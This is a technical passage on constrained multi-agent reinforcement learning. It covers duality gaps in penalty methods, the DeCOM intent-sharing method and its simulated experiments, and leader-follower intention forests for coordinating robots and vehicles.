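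Robot 1 sends robot 2 a single yes or no to indicate whether it needs to enter, and robot 2 sends nothing back. Robot 1 always enters when it needs to, so robot 2 also learns its plan from the message. The result depends on robot 1 doing what it announced.

It also depends on the message arriving. Let $q$ be the probability that a message is lost, whatever its content. The effect of a lost message depends on how robot 2 interprets silence.

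Robot 1 might send a message only when it needs the doorway, so that silence means "no need". If both robots need it and the message is lost, robot 2 takes the silence as permission to enter and they collide. Both need the doorway a quarter of the time, so the collision rate is $0.25q$, which reaches the budget when the loss rate $q$ is 4 per cent.

Alternatively, robot 1 could always report either "need" or "no need", with robot 2 waiting whenever a report is missing. A lost report then never causes a collision, but it wastes the encounter if robot 2 needed the doorway and robot 1 didn't, which also happens a quarter of the time. Success is therefore $0.75 - 0.25q$ under both interpretations.

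| Message loss | Success, either interpretation | Collisions if silence means "no need" | Collisions if silence means "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 4% | 74% | 1% | 0% |
| 20% | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

When every message is lost, waiting on silence becomes the same as the convention, and only robot 1 enters. If the robots instead treat silence as "no need", each enters whenever it needs to. Comparing reward alone would not show this difference at any loss rate.

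For robot 2 to wait when it receives no message, robot 1 must send a message in every encounter instead of in half of them. Robot 2 must also know that a message is due, because it can't notice that one is missing if it doesn't know another robot is on the other side of the wall.

Training could also bring the unsafe interpretation back within budget by making robot 2 wait more often when it receives no message. If 20 per cent of messages were lost, robot 2 could enter in only one in five of the silent encounters where it needs the doorway. This would reduce collisions to 1 per cent, but it would also reduce success from 70 to 54 per cent. Messages do not remove excess caution if the receiver cannot tell a clear doorway from a failed radio.

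### What a duality gap is

Penalty methods rest on the assumption that pricing cost correctly is equivalent to limiting it. In mathematics this is called strong duality. For a policy within the budget, the penalty term in the Lagrangian $\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$ can only add to the return, so for every $\lambda \ge 0$ the highest value of the Lagrangian is at least the best return available within the budget. Each multiplier therefore gives an upper bound on that return. The duality gap is the distance between the lowest of these bounds and the return itself:

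$$\Delta = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\, \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) \;-\; \max_{\pi:\,J_C(\pi)\le d} J_R(\pi).$$

Strong duality means that $\Delta = 0$.

The doorway problem has no duality gap. For identical robots, the upper bound is $1/(2+\lambda) + 0.01\lambda$. Its minimum is 0.18, at $\lambda = 8$, and the robots achieve this value. For robots with separate policies, the lowest bound is 0.50, which the convention achieves. The penalty method therefore solves the problem it is given in both cases. Identical robots lose 0.32 of success because they cannot take different roles, and all silent robots lose a further 0.25 because neither has information about the other's needs.

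For a single agent, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero under two conditions. Rewards must be bounded, and some policy must satisfy every constraint with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition. Their proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time that it spends in each state taking each action:

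$$\nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For one agent, the set of possible occupation measures is convex, meaning that the average of any two is also the occupation measure of some policy. The constrained problem is then a linear program, so strong duality holds.

### Why independent policies can have a gap

The argument breaks down for a team whose members choose independently, as Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Independence adds a further condition on the occupation measure. For two agents it is

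$$\nu(s,a^1,a^2)\;\nu(s) = \nu(s,a^1)\;\nu(s,a^2),$$

where $\nu(s)$ is the total share of time in state $s$, and $\nu(s,a^i)$ is the share in which agent $i$ takes action $a^i$ there, whatever the other does. This condition multiplies unknowns together, so the set of allowed measures is no longer convex.

Suppose two robots patrol a building and can each turn left or right. "Both always left" and "both always right" each satisfy the condition. In the average of the two, the robots turn left together half the time and right together half the time. If each robot independently turned left half the time, they would turn left together only a quarter of the time, so independent robots cannot produce this average.

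Chen and colleagues know of no algorithm that solves the resulting optimisation problem in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows manageably with the size of the problem. Such algorithms exist for one agent with constraints and for a cooperative team without them, so the difficulty comes from combining constraints with agents that choose independently.

Their proof also identifies what the gap measures. Once $\lambda$ is fixed, the penalised problem is an ordinary reward problem, and its best policy can be deterministic. Agents that make no random choices have nothing to coordinate, so a deterministic policy is always factorised. Every upper bound is therefore the same for independent agents as for a team that a single controller directs. The directed team behaves like one agent and has no gap. It follows that

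$$\Delta = \text{best return of a directed team} - \text{best return of independent agents},$$

with both held to the same constraints. The gap is positive exactly when every best policy for the directed team requires the agents to make linked random choices.

Their numerical example fits the patrol, although they state it only in numbers. There is one state, and the robots earn 1 at each step in which they turn the same way. The left corridor has a safety score that increases by 1 whenever both robots patrol it, and the right corridor has another. With a discount of 1/2, earning 1 at every step adds up to 2. Each safety score must reach at least 1/8, so the robots must jointly patrol each corridor about one-sixteenth of the time. If $p$ and $q$ are the robots' probabilities of turning left, they have to

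$$\text{maximise } 2pq + 2(1-p)(1-q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2pq \ge \tfrac18, \quad 2(1-p)(1-q) \ge \tfrac18.$$

The best independent policies have $p = q = 1/4$ or $p = q = 3/4$, with a return of 5/4. The robots separate on three steps out of eight because they rely on independent random choices to visit the less-used corridor often enough. If they shared one coin and both turned left on heads and right on tails, they would never separate. Their return would be 2, and each safety score would be 1. The lowest upper bound is also 2, so the gap from the best independent return is 3/4.

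A penalty method fails in this example. For any pair of multipliers, the best response is for both robots to always turn left or always turn right, depending on which corridor has the higher multiplier. Either policy leaves one corridor unpatrolled. When Chen and colleagues ran the method, it alternated between these two policies and never produced one that met both requirements.

They also prove a general bound on how far such a method can violate its constraints. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ training iterations, but another part, $2\Delta$, does not shrink. When the gap is positive, more training is therefore not guaranteed to end the violation, though a penalty method may still satisfy its constraints because the bound is only an upper limit.

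Chen and colleagues also propose a method without multipliers. It checks the constraints one by one, improves safety if any is violated by more than a tolerance, and otherwise improves reward. In the patrol example, it approached $p = q = 1/4$ from five starting policies and met the requirements after about 2,500 iterations. The robots could still earn only 5/4, because changing the training algorithm doesn't link their choices.

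The alternative can also fail where a penalty works. In a second example, only "both left" earns reward, and one safety score counts the steps on which the robots match. The penalty method found the best policy in one iteration. The alternative never met the safety requirement from starting policies with $p + q = 1$, because its updates preserved that sum, which limits the robots to matching at most half the time.

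Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues found that strong duality can also fail outside fully cooperative teams, in constrained Markov potential games. Agents in these games may have different rewards, but one common function tracks what each gains by changing its own policy. The paper calls the usual Lagrangian approach "inapplicable and potentially unsafe" for these games. Its alternative updates one agent at a time and converges to a Nash policy, which no agent can improve on by changing alone. The doorway policies $a = b = 0.1$ are also a Nash policy, so converging to one does not rule out a poor result.

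### A theorem that appears to say the opposite

A year before the ICLR paper, Khan and Subramanian (2023) proved in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* that strong duality does hold for cooperative teams. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which agents see only part of the state. Their theorem covers bounded costs, finitely many actions and a countable set of observations.

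In the 2023 theorem, Khan and Subramanian have each agent randomise independently, "without any common randomness", so shared randomness doesn't reconcile the two results. The policies do differ in memory. Chen and colleagues let an agent's choice depend only on the current state, whereas Khan and Subramanian also let it depend on the time step and on everything the agent has observed and done.

Memory is enough to remove the gap in the patrol example. Both robots can turn left at the first step and right at every later step, using a common clock instead of a shared coin to coordinate. With a discount of 1/2, the first step has a weight of 1 and all the later steps together have a weight of 1, so the return is 2 and each safety score is 1, without any random choice.

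But the disagreement remains if the robots patrol only once per episode. Each robot chooses one corridor, and nothing after that earns reward or affects safety. Each corridor must receive a joint patrol with probability at least 1/16. Under this constraint, independent robots match with probability at most 0.625, while robots with a shared coin can always match. A clock can't close this gap of 0.375 because there is no later step at which to use it. This version meets all the stated assumptions of the 2023 theorem, so the theorem is incorrect as stated.

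The proof relies on a minimax theorem that requires a convex set of policies and a Lagrangian that is convex over that set. Khan and Subramanian apply the theorem to independent mixtures, in which each agent privately draws a policy at the start, but these mixtures don't meet both requirements at once. If we average whole mixtures, the Lagrangian is convex, but the average of two independent mixtures is usually not independent, as with "both left" and "both right". If we average each robot's policy separately, the result is independent, but the Lagrangian is no longer convex. Halfway between "both left" and "both right", each robot then turns left with probability 1/2, so they match only half the time.

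The same researchers have since changed their position. *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (Khan and Subramanian, 2025) states that strong duality in general requires joint randomisation. In the abstract of *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, an August 2026 talk on their joint work, Subramanian (2026) reports that there is no gap when agents mix jointly over their policies, but that a counterexample shows a gap can exist when they mix independently. This agrees with Chen and colleagues. The conflict was real, and the later work resolves it by changing the class of policies the theorem covers.

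The 2025 paper also shows how little shared randomness is needed. If each agent privately draws a policy at the start, the team can do no better than if its agents randomised independently at each step. If the agents instead make one joint draw, a mixture of deterministic policies can match any joint mixture of random policies. A fleet could therefore store several fixed sets of policies and use a common random number to select one before each episode, without further communication for this purpose.

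### What communication can repair

A duality gap that comes from independent random choices disappears if the agents share a random draw. An intent message can provide this shared draw if one robot chooses at random and announces the result. In the patrol example, a message that only describes the state would not help, because both robots already know the state.

A shared random number contains no information about whether robot 1 needs to pass, so raising success at the doorway above 50 per cent requires a message based on robot 1's private information. The convention already achieves 50 per cent, the most possible without that information. If a designer accepts that rate, a radio link only adds a new way to fail.

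Even with no gap, knowing the best multipliers isn't always enough to find a safe policy. When the patrol robots share a coin, the best multipliers are both zero. At those values, always going left, always going right and any mixture of the two all earn the same. Only mixtures that use each corridor at least one-sixteenth of the time meet the requirements, and the choice of mixture can't be read from the multipliers. Khan and Subramanian (2023) similarly warned that a policy that is optimal for the best multiplier may still violate the constraints.

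One remedy is to save the policies that training alternates between and have the robots jointly draw one for each episode. In the patrol example, this meets both requirements on average, but each episode still leaves one corridor empty, so it would not satisfy a designer who wanted both corridors patrolled in every episode.

Under a zero budget, no policy can stay strictly below the limit, so Slater's condition fails and training may have no finite multiplier to converge to. At the doorway, identical silent robots would enter less and less often as the multiplier rose, and their success rate would fall towards zero. The convention still succeeds half the time. Announcing need succeeds three-quarters of the time if no messages are lost. If messages are lost, it avoids collisions only if silence means "wait".

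## DeCOM, in which agents announce a provisional action and then adjust it

In the doorway example, only robot 1 sent a message, and robot 2 always gave way. In *DeCOM* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2023), every agent announces what it is about to do, and training determines which agents adjust. Each agent has one network that proposes an action and another that corrects the proposal after the agent receives messages from its neighbours.

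*DeCOM* appeared at AAAI, an artificial-intelligence conference, in 2023, but Yang, Ding and colleagues (2021) had already reported the same figures in a preprint of the paper.

### From base action to final action

At each time step, agent $i$ draws a base action from its own observation:

$$b_i \sim f_i(\cdot \mid o_i).$$

It sends $b_i$ to its neighbours, meaning the agents that can communicate with it, and receives their base actions, written $b_{\mathcal{N}_i}$. It then adds a scaled correction and acts:

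$$a_i = b_i + \kappa\, g_i(o_i, b_i, b_{\mathcal{N}_i}).$$

The network $f_i$ is the base policy and $g_i$ is the correction, which the paper calls the perturbation policy. The designer fixes the scale $\kappa$ before training. (The paper writes it as $\lambda$, but it is not a Lagrange multiplier.)

Suppose two robots approach a crossing and an action is a speed in metres per second. Robot 1 announces 1.0 and robot 2 announces 0.9. With $\kappa = 1$, a correction of $-0.6$ slows robot 2 to 0.3 while robot 1 continues. If robot 1 had announced 0, robot 2 could have kept its speed, even if its observations were the same.

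Random base actions can also break ties between identical robots. Suppose that, at the doorway, each robot that needs to pass announces a random number between 0 and 1, and each robot that doesn't need to pass announces $-1$. A final action above zero means "enter". If both numbers are positive, the robot with the smaller one applies a correction of $-1$, which makes its final action negative, and the other applies no correction. The robots never collide and succeed in 75 per cent of encounters, even though both run the same policy, whereas identical silent robots succeeded in 18 per cent.

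Yang and colleagues present a proof that the best DeCOM policy has the same return and costs as the best ordinary joint policy, in which agents act on their own observations. Splitting the policy into a base policy and a correction loses nothing, because a correction of zero leaves the base policy unchanged. But the doorway is a counterexample to equality, since independent policies cannot exceed 50 per cent there and DeCOM can. The correct claim is that the best DeCOM policy is at least as good as the best ordinary one.

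All agents adjust their actions at the same time, so each one responds to its neighbours' proposed actions rather than their final ones. *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* (2021) calls this mismatch "message deceiving".

### Separate training for reward and cost

DeCOM trains the base policy on reward alone and the correction on constraint violation alone, whereas Lagrangian training combines reward and cost in one objective. Centralized critics estimate the return and each type of cost from the full state and all the agents' final actions.

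The base policy follows the gradient

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J_R \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log f_i(b_i \mid o_i)\,Q_R(s,a) + \nabla_{\theta_i} Q_R(s,a)\big],$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of $f_i$ and $Q_R$ is the reward critic's estimate. The first term makes base actions that led to high reward more probable. The second follows the effect of $b_i$ through the final actions, including those of the neighbours who received it. Training can therefore change an announcement because of how the neighbours react to it. Nothing in this update requires the announcement to stay close to what the sender will do.

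For a cost of type $j$ with limit $d_j$, the correction's parameters $\phi$ reduce the squared violation loss

$$L_j(\phi) = \big(\max(0,\; J_{C_j} - d_j)\big)^2.$$

If there are several limits, each update works on the one with the largest loss. A cap on the length of the gradient prevents very large steps.

The gradient of this loss is the gradient of the cost multiplied by $2(J_{C_j} - d_j)$ while the team is over the limit, and zero otherwise. For the five costs used earlier to illustrate the Lagrange multiplier (45, 45, 35, 25 and 10, with a budget of 25), this weight would be 40, 40, 20, 0 and 0. Because past violations don't add to the weight, it falls to zero as soon as the cost reaches the budget, whereas the multiplier was still at its peak at that point.

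Early in training, the cost critic's prediction for a whole episode is unreliable, so Yang and colleagues also estimate the violation at each time step. They add the cost so far to the critic's prediction of the remaining cost, then subtract the limit. If a team with a limit of 25 has incurred 18 units by step 40 and the critic predicts 12 more, the estimated violation is 5.

This separation should help exploration. The base policy's update contains no cost term, so violations do not directly discourage the agents from proposing rewarding but risky actions. Training also adds random noise to the actions or corrections so the agents keep trying alternatives.

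Training does not remove excess caution, however, because the correction never learns from reward. Suppose the correction makes both robots at the doorway stop whenever both announce that they will enter. They never collide, so the violation loss is zero, as it is when only one robot stops. But the team then succeeds only when exactly one robot announces entry, so the bound for independent policies applies to the announcements, and success cannot exceed 50 per cent whatever the base policies learn. Because the loss is already zero, the correction has no gradient towards making only one robot stop, which would give 75 per cent.

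### The convergence theorem

Yang and colleagues state a convergence theorem for the correction alone. It holds the base policy fixed and assumes that training can compute every violation loss exactly. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and sufficiently small steps, it says that the loss comes within

$$\frac{2\varepsilon + \tau G^2}{2F}$$

of the lowest value that any correction can achieve. Here $\tau$ is the step size, $G$ is the cap on the gradient's length, and $F$ equals 1 unless the cap is still shortening the gradient at the end, when it is smaller. The number of updates needed is at most $R^2/(2\tau\varepsilon)$, where $R$ is the distance from the starting parameters to the nearest best ones. If some correction meets every limit, the lowest loss is zero, and the remaining violation is at most the square root of the expression above.

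In practice, the base policy changes in every round, so the correction must keep adapting to new proposals. Chen and colleagues note that the theorem does not establish that the full algorithm converges. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their training curves instead. The experiments also used only one correction update per round, although the theorem requires enough updates to converge.

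The theorem also does not hold as stated for the neural networks that DeCOM uses, because their losses are generally not convex. It assumes a smooth loss, but a smooth loss can have several local minima. Suppose the limit is 25 and training starts at a local minimum where the cost is 30, while a quite different correction would bring the cost to 25. The gradient at that minimum is zero, so the parameters never move and the team stays 5 units over its limit, however small the steps. The proof in the preprint's appendix does not cover this case because it omits a term that can be left out only when the loss is convex.

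### Four simulated tasks

Yang and colleagues compared full DeCOM with two versions in which agents share nothing. In DeCOM-N, the correction uses the agent's observation and its own base action but not the neighbours' base actions. In DeCOM-I, it uses only the observation. The other baselines were fixed penalties and a Lagrangian method that extends a single-agent algorithm to the team's average reward and cost. They did not test against MACPO or MAPPO-Lagrangian.

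The figures below are means over three independently trained teams, or five for the sensor task. The unconstrained team is trained with the fixed-penalty method, using a penalty of zero.

| Measure (limit) | Full DeCOM | DeCOM-N | DeCOM-I | Lagrangian | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure with unsafe regions: reward | −1.24 | −1.20 | −0.74 | −1.52 | 1.67 |
| Region 1 cost (0.6) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
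| Region 2 cost (0.8) | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.47 | 1.41 |
| Region 3 cost (1.0) | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 2.38 | 2.02 |
| Treasure with equal travel: reward | 3.76 | 4.36 | 3.37 | −1.41 | 4.46 |
| Travel unfairness (0) | 8.11 | 9.22 | 8.05 | 8.99 | 8.91 |
| Sensors: reward | 58.41 | 51.93 | 34.67 | 46.79 | 62.26 |
| Turning cost (20) | 58.90 | 32.88 | 58.19 | 80.82 | 69.65 |
| Fleet: revenue | 19,287 | 18,668 | 19,005 | 18,819 | 18,945 |
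| Demand-supply gap (90) | 89.11 | 105.57 | 97.33 | 103.22 | 100.29 |
| Income unfairness (60) | 62.99 | 89.61 | 70.40 | 82.54 | 74.57 |

The Lagrangian team had higher costs than the unconstrained team on every measure in the table. A working penalty should lower cost, so these runs probably reflect failed training. The paper reports that the Lagrangian method's training curve in the unsafe-region task fluctuated heavily and never settled. DeCOM's advantage over this baseline is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a well-tuned penalty, and the versions without sharing are the more useful comparison.

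That comparison is also complicated, because removing the messages has two effects. The agents have less information when they act, and the base policies lose the part of their gradient that passes through the neighbours' corrections. One could separate these effects by training a team with messages and then blocking or scrambling the messages during evaluation. Yang and colleagues do not report such a test.

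### Unsafe regions that each agent can see

In the first task, three hunters collect treasures and deliver them to a bank, a fourth moving agent. Three regions of the map are unsafe, and an agent incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends in one. The team's cost is the average over the four agents, so a limit of 0.6 allows the whole team 2.4 agent-steps in the unsafe regions per 25-step episode.

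All three versions of DeCOM met all three limits. Sharing made little difference to cost, and DeCOM-I, whose correction uses the least information, earned the highest reward of the three. Yang and colleagues explain that an agent can avoid the regions using its own observation, which includes its distance from them. The cost also depends only on the agent's own position, so entering a region is not a joint violation.

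Full DeCOM's costs were between 56 and 72 per cent of their limits. DeCOM-I earned more reward at similar cost, so the full version probably missed some reward it could have earned within the limits. But the mean rewards differed by 0.50, with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.45, and three runs are too few to be sure.

Hunters can also collide with one another, and counting these collisions would have directly tested the intent messages. However, the task deducts collisions from the reward, and the paper doesn't report them separately.

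### Travel distance and sensor turning

The second task removes the unsafe regions and instead defines the cost at each step as the difference between the longest and shortest total distances that agents have travelled so far. The limit of zero requires all four agents to move exactly the same distance at every step, and no method came close to meeting it.

Yang and colleagues argue that communication is more useful here because fairness requires more interaction between agents. Full DeCOM had lower unfairness than DeCOM-N (8.11 against 9.22), but DeCOM-I reached 8.05 without sharing anything. A base action is also a poor message here because it conveys only an agent's next move, while the cost depends mainly on how far each agent has already travelled. A running total of that distance would be more informative, but it would describe past movement rather than intent.

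The system did best on this task when the scale $\kappa$ was only 0.01, so that a correction of 1 would shift a coordinate by just 0.01 in a range from $-1$ to 1. When Yang and colleagues tried larger values, unfairness rose to 10.33 at 0.1 and 15.06 at 2, and every larger setting did worse than the unconstrained team's 8.91.

In the third task, five sensors turn to keep four moving objects in view, and the cost is the average angle they turn. The limit of 20 over 101 steps allows each sensor about 0.2 units of turning per step, although it can turn by up to 5. No method met the limit. DeCOM-N came closest at 32.88, which is 64 per cent over the limit, while full DeCOM reached 58.90. Full DeCOM captured more objects than DeCOM-N, 21.05 against 13.75, which would fit the idea that sensors with shared plans avoid following the same target. But the results varied too much between runs to be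 sure, and DeCOM-N's captures had a standard deviation of 9.79.

Missing information about other agents did not cause the failure to meet the cost limit, because each sensor controls its own share of the cost. The correction only had to learn to turn the sensors less. Sensors that never moved would have met the limit immediately, though they would have seen fewer objects.

### Five hundred vehicles in Chengdu

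The largest experiment simulates 500 ride-hailing vehicles in Chengdu, China, using data on about a million orders from November 2016. Yang and colleagues divide the urban area into 103 hexagonal cells of roughly one square kilometre each. Each episode runs from 6 a.m. to noon in 36 ten-minute steps. At each step, idle drivers choose whether to stay or move to an adjacent cell, and the simulator then assigns waiting orders to idle drivers at random.

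One limit is on the demand-supply gap, or how much the distribution of idle vehicles differs from that of orders. The other is on unfairness, measured as the squared difference between each driver's accumulated income and the average.

Like a collision, the gap is a joint cost. If three idle drivers see the same order waiting in a neighboring cell, any one of them would be right to go there, provided the others stayed put. If all three go, two find no passenger, and the cells they left may have no driver for the next order.

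Sharing helped here. Full DeCOM had a gap of 89.11, just within the limit of 90, while DeCOM-N had a gap of 105.57. Full DeCOM also earned 3.3 per cent more revenue, 19,287 against 18,668. DeCOM-I, the stronger version without sharing, had a gap of 97.33, and full DeCOM earned 1.5 per cent more revenue than it did, so the advantage was about half as large. DeCOM-I is probably the fairer comparison, because DeCOM-N seems to have trained badly. DeCOM-N's correction receives everything that DeCOM-I's does and could learn to ignore the extra input, yet it did worse.

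Income unfairness also fell, from 89.61 in DeCOM-N and 70.40 in DeCOM-I to 62.99 in full DeCOM, but this was still above the limit of 60. The paper's text says that full DeCOM satisfied both constraints, which contradicts the results table. According to a later passage, the system did violate constraints in the fleet task. The preprint suggests that slightly more training would probably have brought unfairness within the limit.

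The messages may have reduced unfairness without addressing income directly, as a side effect of a smaller gap. *RideSkill* (2026), which presents another system for managing ride-hailing fleets, reports that moving idle vehicles to busy areas made outcomes more equal without a separate fairness mechanism, because idle vehicles typically have lower incomes.

The reward and the cost constraint also favored the same behavior in this task. Full DeCOM earned more than the unconstrained team because vehicles near waiting passengers both narrow the gap and collect fares. The result shows better coordination, but it doesn't show that messages let a team work closer to a safety limit when doing so reduces reward.

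The base action that a driver announces in this task is a set of three weights rather than a destination. The driver scores each cell by applying the weights to the number of idle drivers there, the number of orders there and the time. With a weight of $-1$ per idle driver, 2 per order and 0 for time, a cell with four idle drivers and six orders scores 8, and a cell with one idle driver and three orders scores 5. The driver then picks a destination at random, with probabilities based on the scores. A neighbour that receives the weights therefore learns how the driver ranks cells but can only estimate which one it will choose. Sharing the weights was still apparently enough to spread the fleet more evenly.

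### When a provisional action is worth sending

The fleet task is the only one of the four in which full DeCOM beat both versions without sharing on reward and on every constrained cost. The task's main cost depends on what many nearby agents choose at the same moment, and a driver who sees only the current positions cannot tell which cell the others will pick next. An agent doesn't need announcements to avoid a fixed hazard it can see, or to correct its own behaviour when it turns too often. Before adding a message channel, a designer should therefore check whether an agent would act differently if it knew its neighbours' next moves.

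Even then, messages between agents may not be the simplest way to supply the information. *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also repositions vehicles under a constraint, in this case on how accessible the service is across a city. A central controller knows where every vehicle is and sends each driver an instruction, so drivers don't need to announce their plans to one another. Yang and colleagues reject central control because computing joint actions scales poorly to large teams. Their argument is weaker for a ride-hailing company that already tracks its whole fleet than for robots that can communicate only with nearby machines.

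As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated these results or compared DeCOM directly with MACPO or MAPPO-Lagrangian. Zheng and colleagues leave DeCOM out of their package-pushing comparison, although announcing the next push could plausibly help there. The evidence that DeCOM's messages help therefore comes mainly from one simulated fleet, trained three times, in which vehicles could not collide with each other.

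## Leader-follower intention sharing, and plans that are announced but not carried out

DeCOM's agents all correct their announced actions at the same time, so each one responds to actions its neighbours may no longer take. Suppose two robots reach a doorway from opposite sides and both announce "go". Each switches to "wait" because the other is coming, and neither moves. If both announce "wait", each switches to "go" because the way seems clear, and they collide.

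A message mismatch is a difference between the intention an agent announces and the action it then takes. Neither robot sets out to mislead the other. Liu, Wan and colleagues propose a remedy in *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest*. In their notation, agent 1 announces $\tilde u_1 = \pi(o_1)$ from its own observation, hears $\tilde u_2$, and takes the action $u_1 = \pi(o_1, \tilde u_2)$. There is a mismatch if $u_1 \neq \tilde u_1$, and it does harm if the final pair of actions is worth less than the announced pair:

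$$Q(u_1, u_2) < Q(\tilde u_1, \tilde u_2),$$

where $Q$ is the expected future reward. When both robots switch from "go" to "wait", the mismatch prevents a collision and wastes some time. When both switch from "wait" to "go", it causes one.

Agents can't always stick to what they announced, because messages would then never change anyone's action and would be useless. DeCOM's fixed scale $\kappa$ limits how far a correction can move the announced action. At $\kappa = 0.01$ an announcement is almost exactly right, but a robot that has announced full speed can hardly brake. At $\kappa = 1$ it can brake, but its neighbours can no longer rely on what it announced. Suppose robot 2 follows robot 1, which announces a speed of 1 metre per second, and plans accordingly. If a third robot, outside robot 2's radio range, then announces that it will cut in, robot 1 brakes and robot 2 no longer has the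 gap it planned for.

More rounds of announcements do not necessarily help. *Learning Multi-Agent Intention-Aware Communication for Optimal Multi-Order Execution in Finance* (2023) describes trading agents that exchange intended actions over several rounds, using each round's intentions to form the next. If the doorway robots did this and always reacted in the same way, they would alternate between "go, go" and "wait, wait", and the outcome would depend on whether the number of rounds was odd or even. Random choice can break the tie. If each robot changes its announcement with probability 1/2 whenever the two match, about 3 per cent of ties remain after five rounds, and the robots can agree to wait in those cases.

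### How the forest decides who leads

In Liu and colleagues' method, intentions are sent only from leaders to followers. A leader chooses its action, sends it to its followers and keeps it unchanged for that time step. The followers choose their actions after receiving the message. They can rely on it because the leader has already decided, so the action it announces is the one it takes. The two-robot doorway scheme in which only robot 1 announced its need worked the same way.

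With more agents, the links must not form a loop, or an agent could be left waiting for a message that depends on its own. Liu and colleagues arrange the agents in a leader-follower forest, a set of separate trees. The root of each tree chooses its action without receiving any other agent's intention, and every other agent receives the actions of all the agents above it in its tree. All agents also share encoded observations.

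The agents work out a new forest at each time step. A neural network turns each agent's observation and tentative action into a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_i$. The weight

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l\neq i}\exp(q_i^\top k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

then measures how much agent $i$ depends on agent $j$, where $d_k$ is the length of the vectors. Each agent's weights add up to 1. The invented weights below are for four robots.

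| | on A | on B | on C | on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A depends | – | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B depends | 0.7 | – | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C depends | 0.3 | 0.1 | – | 0.6 |
| D depends | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | – |
| Total | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The others depend most on C, so C becomes a root. The program then finds the strongest link from an unplaced robot to a placed one, which is D's link to C, at 0.8. D depends on no other robot more, so it becomes C's follower. The strongest remaining link is from A to C, at 0.3, but A depends more on B, which has no place yet. The program therefore starts a new tree instead of attaching A to C. A becomes the root because it has a higher total than B, and B becomes A's follower. No loop can form, because each robot attaches only to one that already has a place.

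### Training the agents and the forest

Training has two stages, one for the agents' choices and one for the forest. For the choices, each agent learns a value for each of its actions, and the sum of these values estimates the team's return. (A further term, which depends on the full state and the forest, is available only during training.)

Such a sum normally cannot represent the rewards at a doorway. Suppose both robots need to pass, and the team earns 1 if exactly one enters and 0 otherwise. If the team's value were $Q_1(a_1) + Q_2(a_2)$, the values of "go, go" and "wait, wait" would add up to the same number as the values of "go, wait" and "wait, go". The true rewards add up to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second. In the forest, the follower's value depends on its leader's action, so $Q_2$ can be 1 for entering when the leader waits and 0 for entering when the leader goes. The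 sum can then fit all four cases.

For the forest, training treats the dependency weights as an action and rewards it with

$$r_c = V(s, w) + \alpha \sum_i \big[v_i(\text{with messages}) - v_i(\text{without})\big].$$

Here $V$ estimates how good the forest $w$ is in state $s$, and $v_i$ measures how clearly agent $i$ prefers its best action to its second best. The forest therefore earns reward when messages make the agents more decisive. An agent can be decisive and wrong, so a good result also depends on $V$. Neither term includes a safety cost.

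### What the forest achieved

Liu and colleagues began with one-step games for two agents that act at random while they learn. When only one agent shared its intention, the pair reliably found the best joint action. When neither or both shared, learning was unstable and the pair missed it.

The larger test had eight predators hunting eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid, and each predator saw only the 5 × 5 cells around it. Two neighbouring predators that attempt a catch together earn the team 10 points, while a predator that tries alone incurs a penalty. At a penalty of 2, an attempt gains points on average only if the partner joins in with a probability above 1/6, and predators that are still exploring rarely coincide that often. If a follower receives a message that its leader is attempting a catch, its own attempt will succeed, but the leader still has to choose first, without information about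 whether the follower will join.

Agents communicating through the forest learned quickly at every penalty tested. CommNet, which shares encoded observations, failed once the penalty reached 1.25. Intention Sharing, the method from *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Sung, 2021), also failed, although every agent broadcasts its plans. At a penalty of 2.25, Liu and colleagues tried other ways of routing intentions. Agents that revised their actions after hearing one another through an attention network could not solve the task, but agents that announced their intentions one by one in a fixed order could. Agents using the fixed order learned faster at first than those using the learned forest, but finished with less reward. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the one-way flow of intentions, which a designer can impose without learning a forest.

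The forest also won more often than the earlier communication methods on four difficult StarCraft battle maps, over five training runs per method. Replacing the sum of the agents' values with QMIX, a more flexible way of combining them, raised the earlier methods' win rates, but not to the forest's level. The forest learned faster with the sum than with QMIX on two of the maps.

### What a leader gives up

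A leader chooses without knowing what its followers intend. Suppose the follower is a loaded forklift that will soon turn left or go straight. The leader may be able to see from the shared observations that the forklift is heavy and close, but not which way it will go, so the leader has to allow for both. Making the forklift the leader would solve this, but the forklift would then choose without knowing the intentions of any robot that follows it.

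Two followers of the same leader also choose their actions without receiving each other's plans. If the leader announces "wait" and both followers plan to enter the gap it leaves, they may collide even though every announcement was accurate. Robots in different trees can collide for the same reason. A forest that removes message mismatch can therefore still allow joint violations, unless every two robots that might collide are on the same branch, one above the other.

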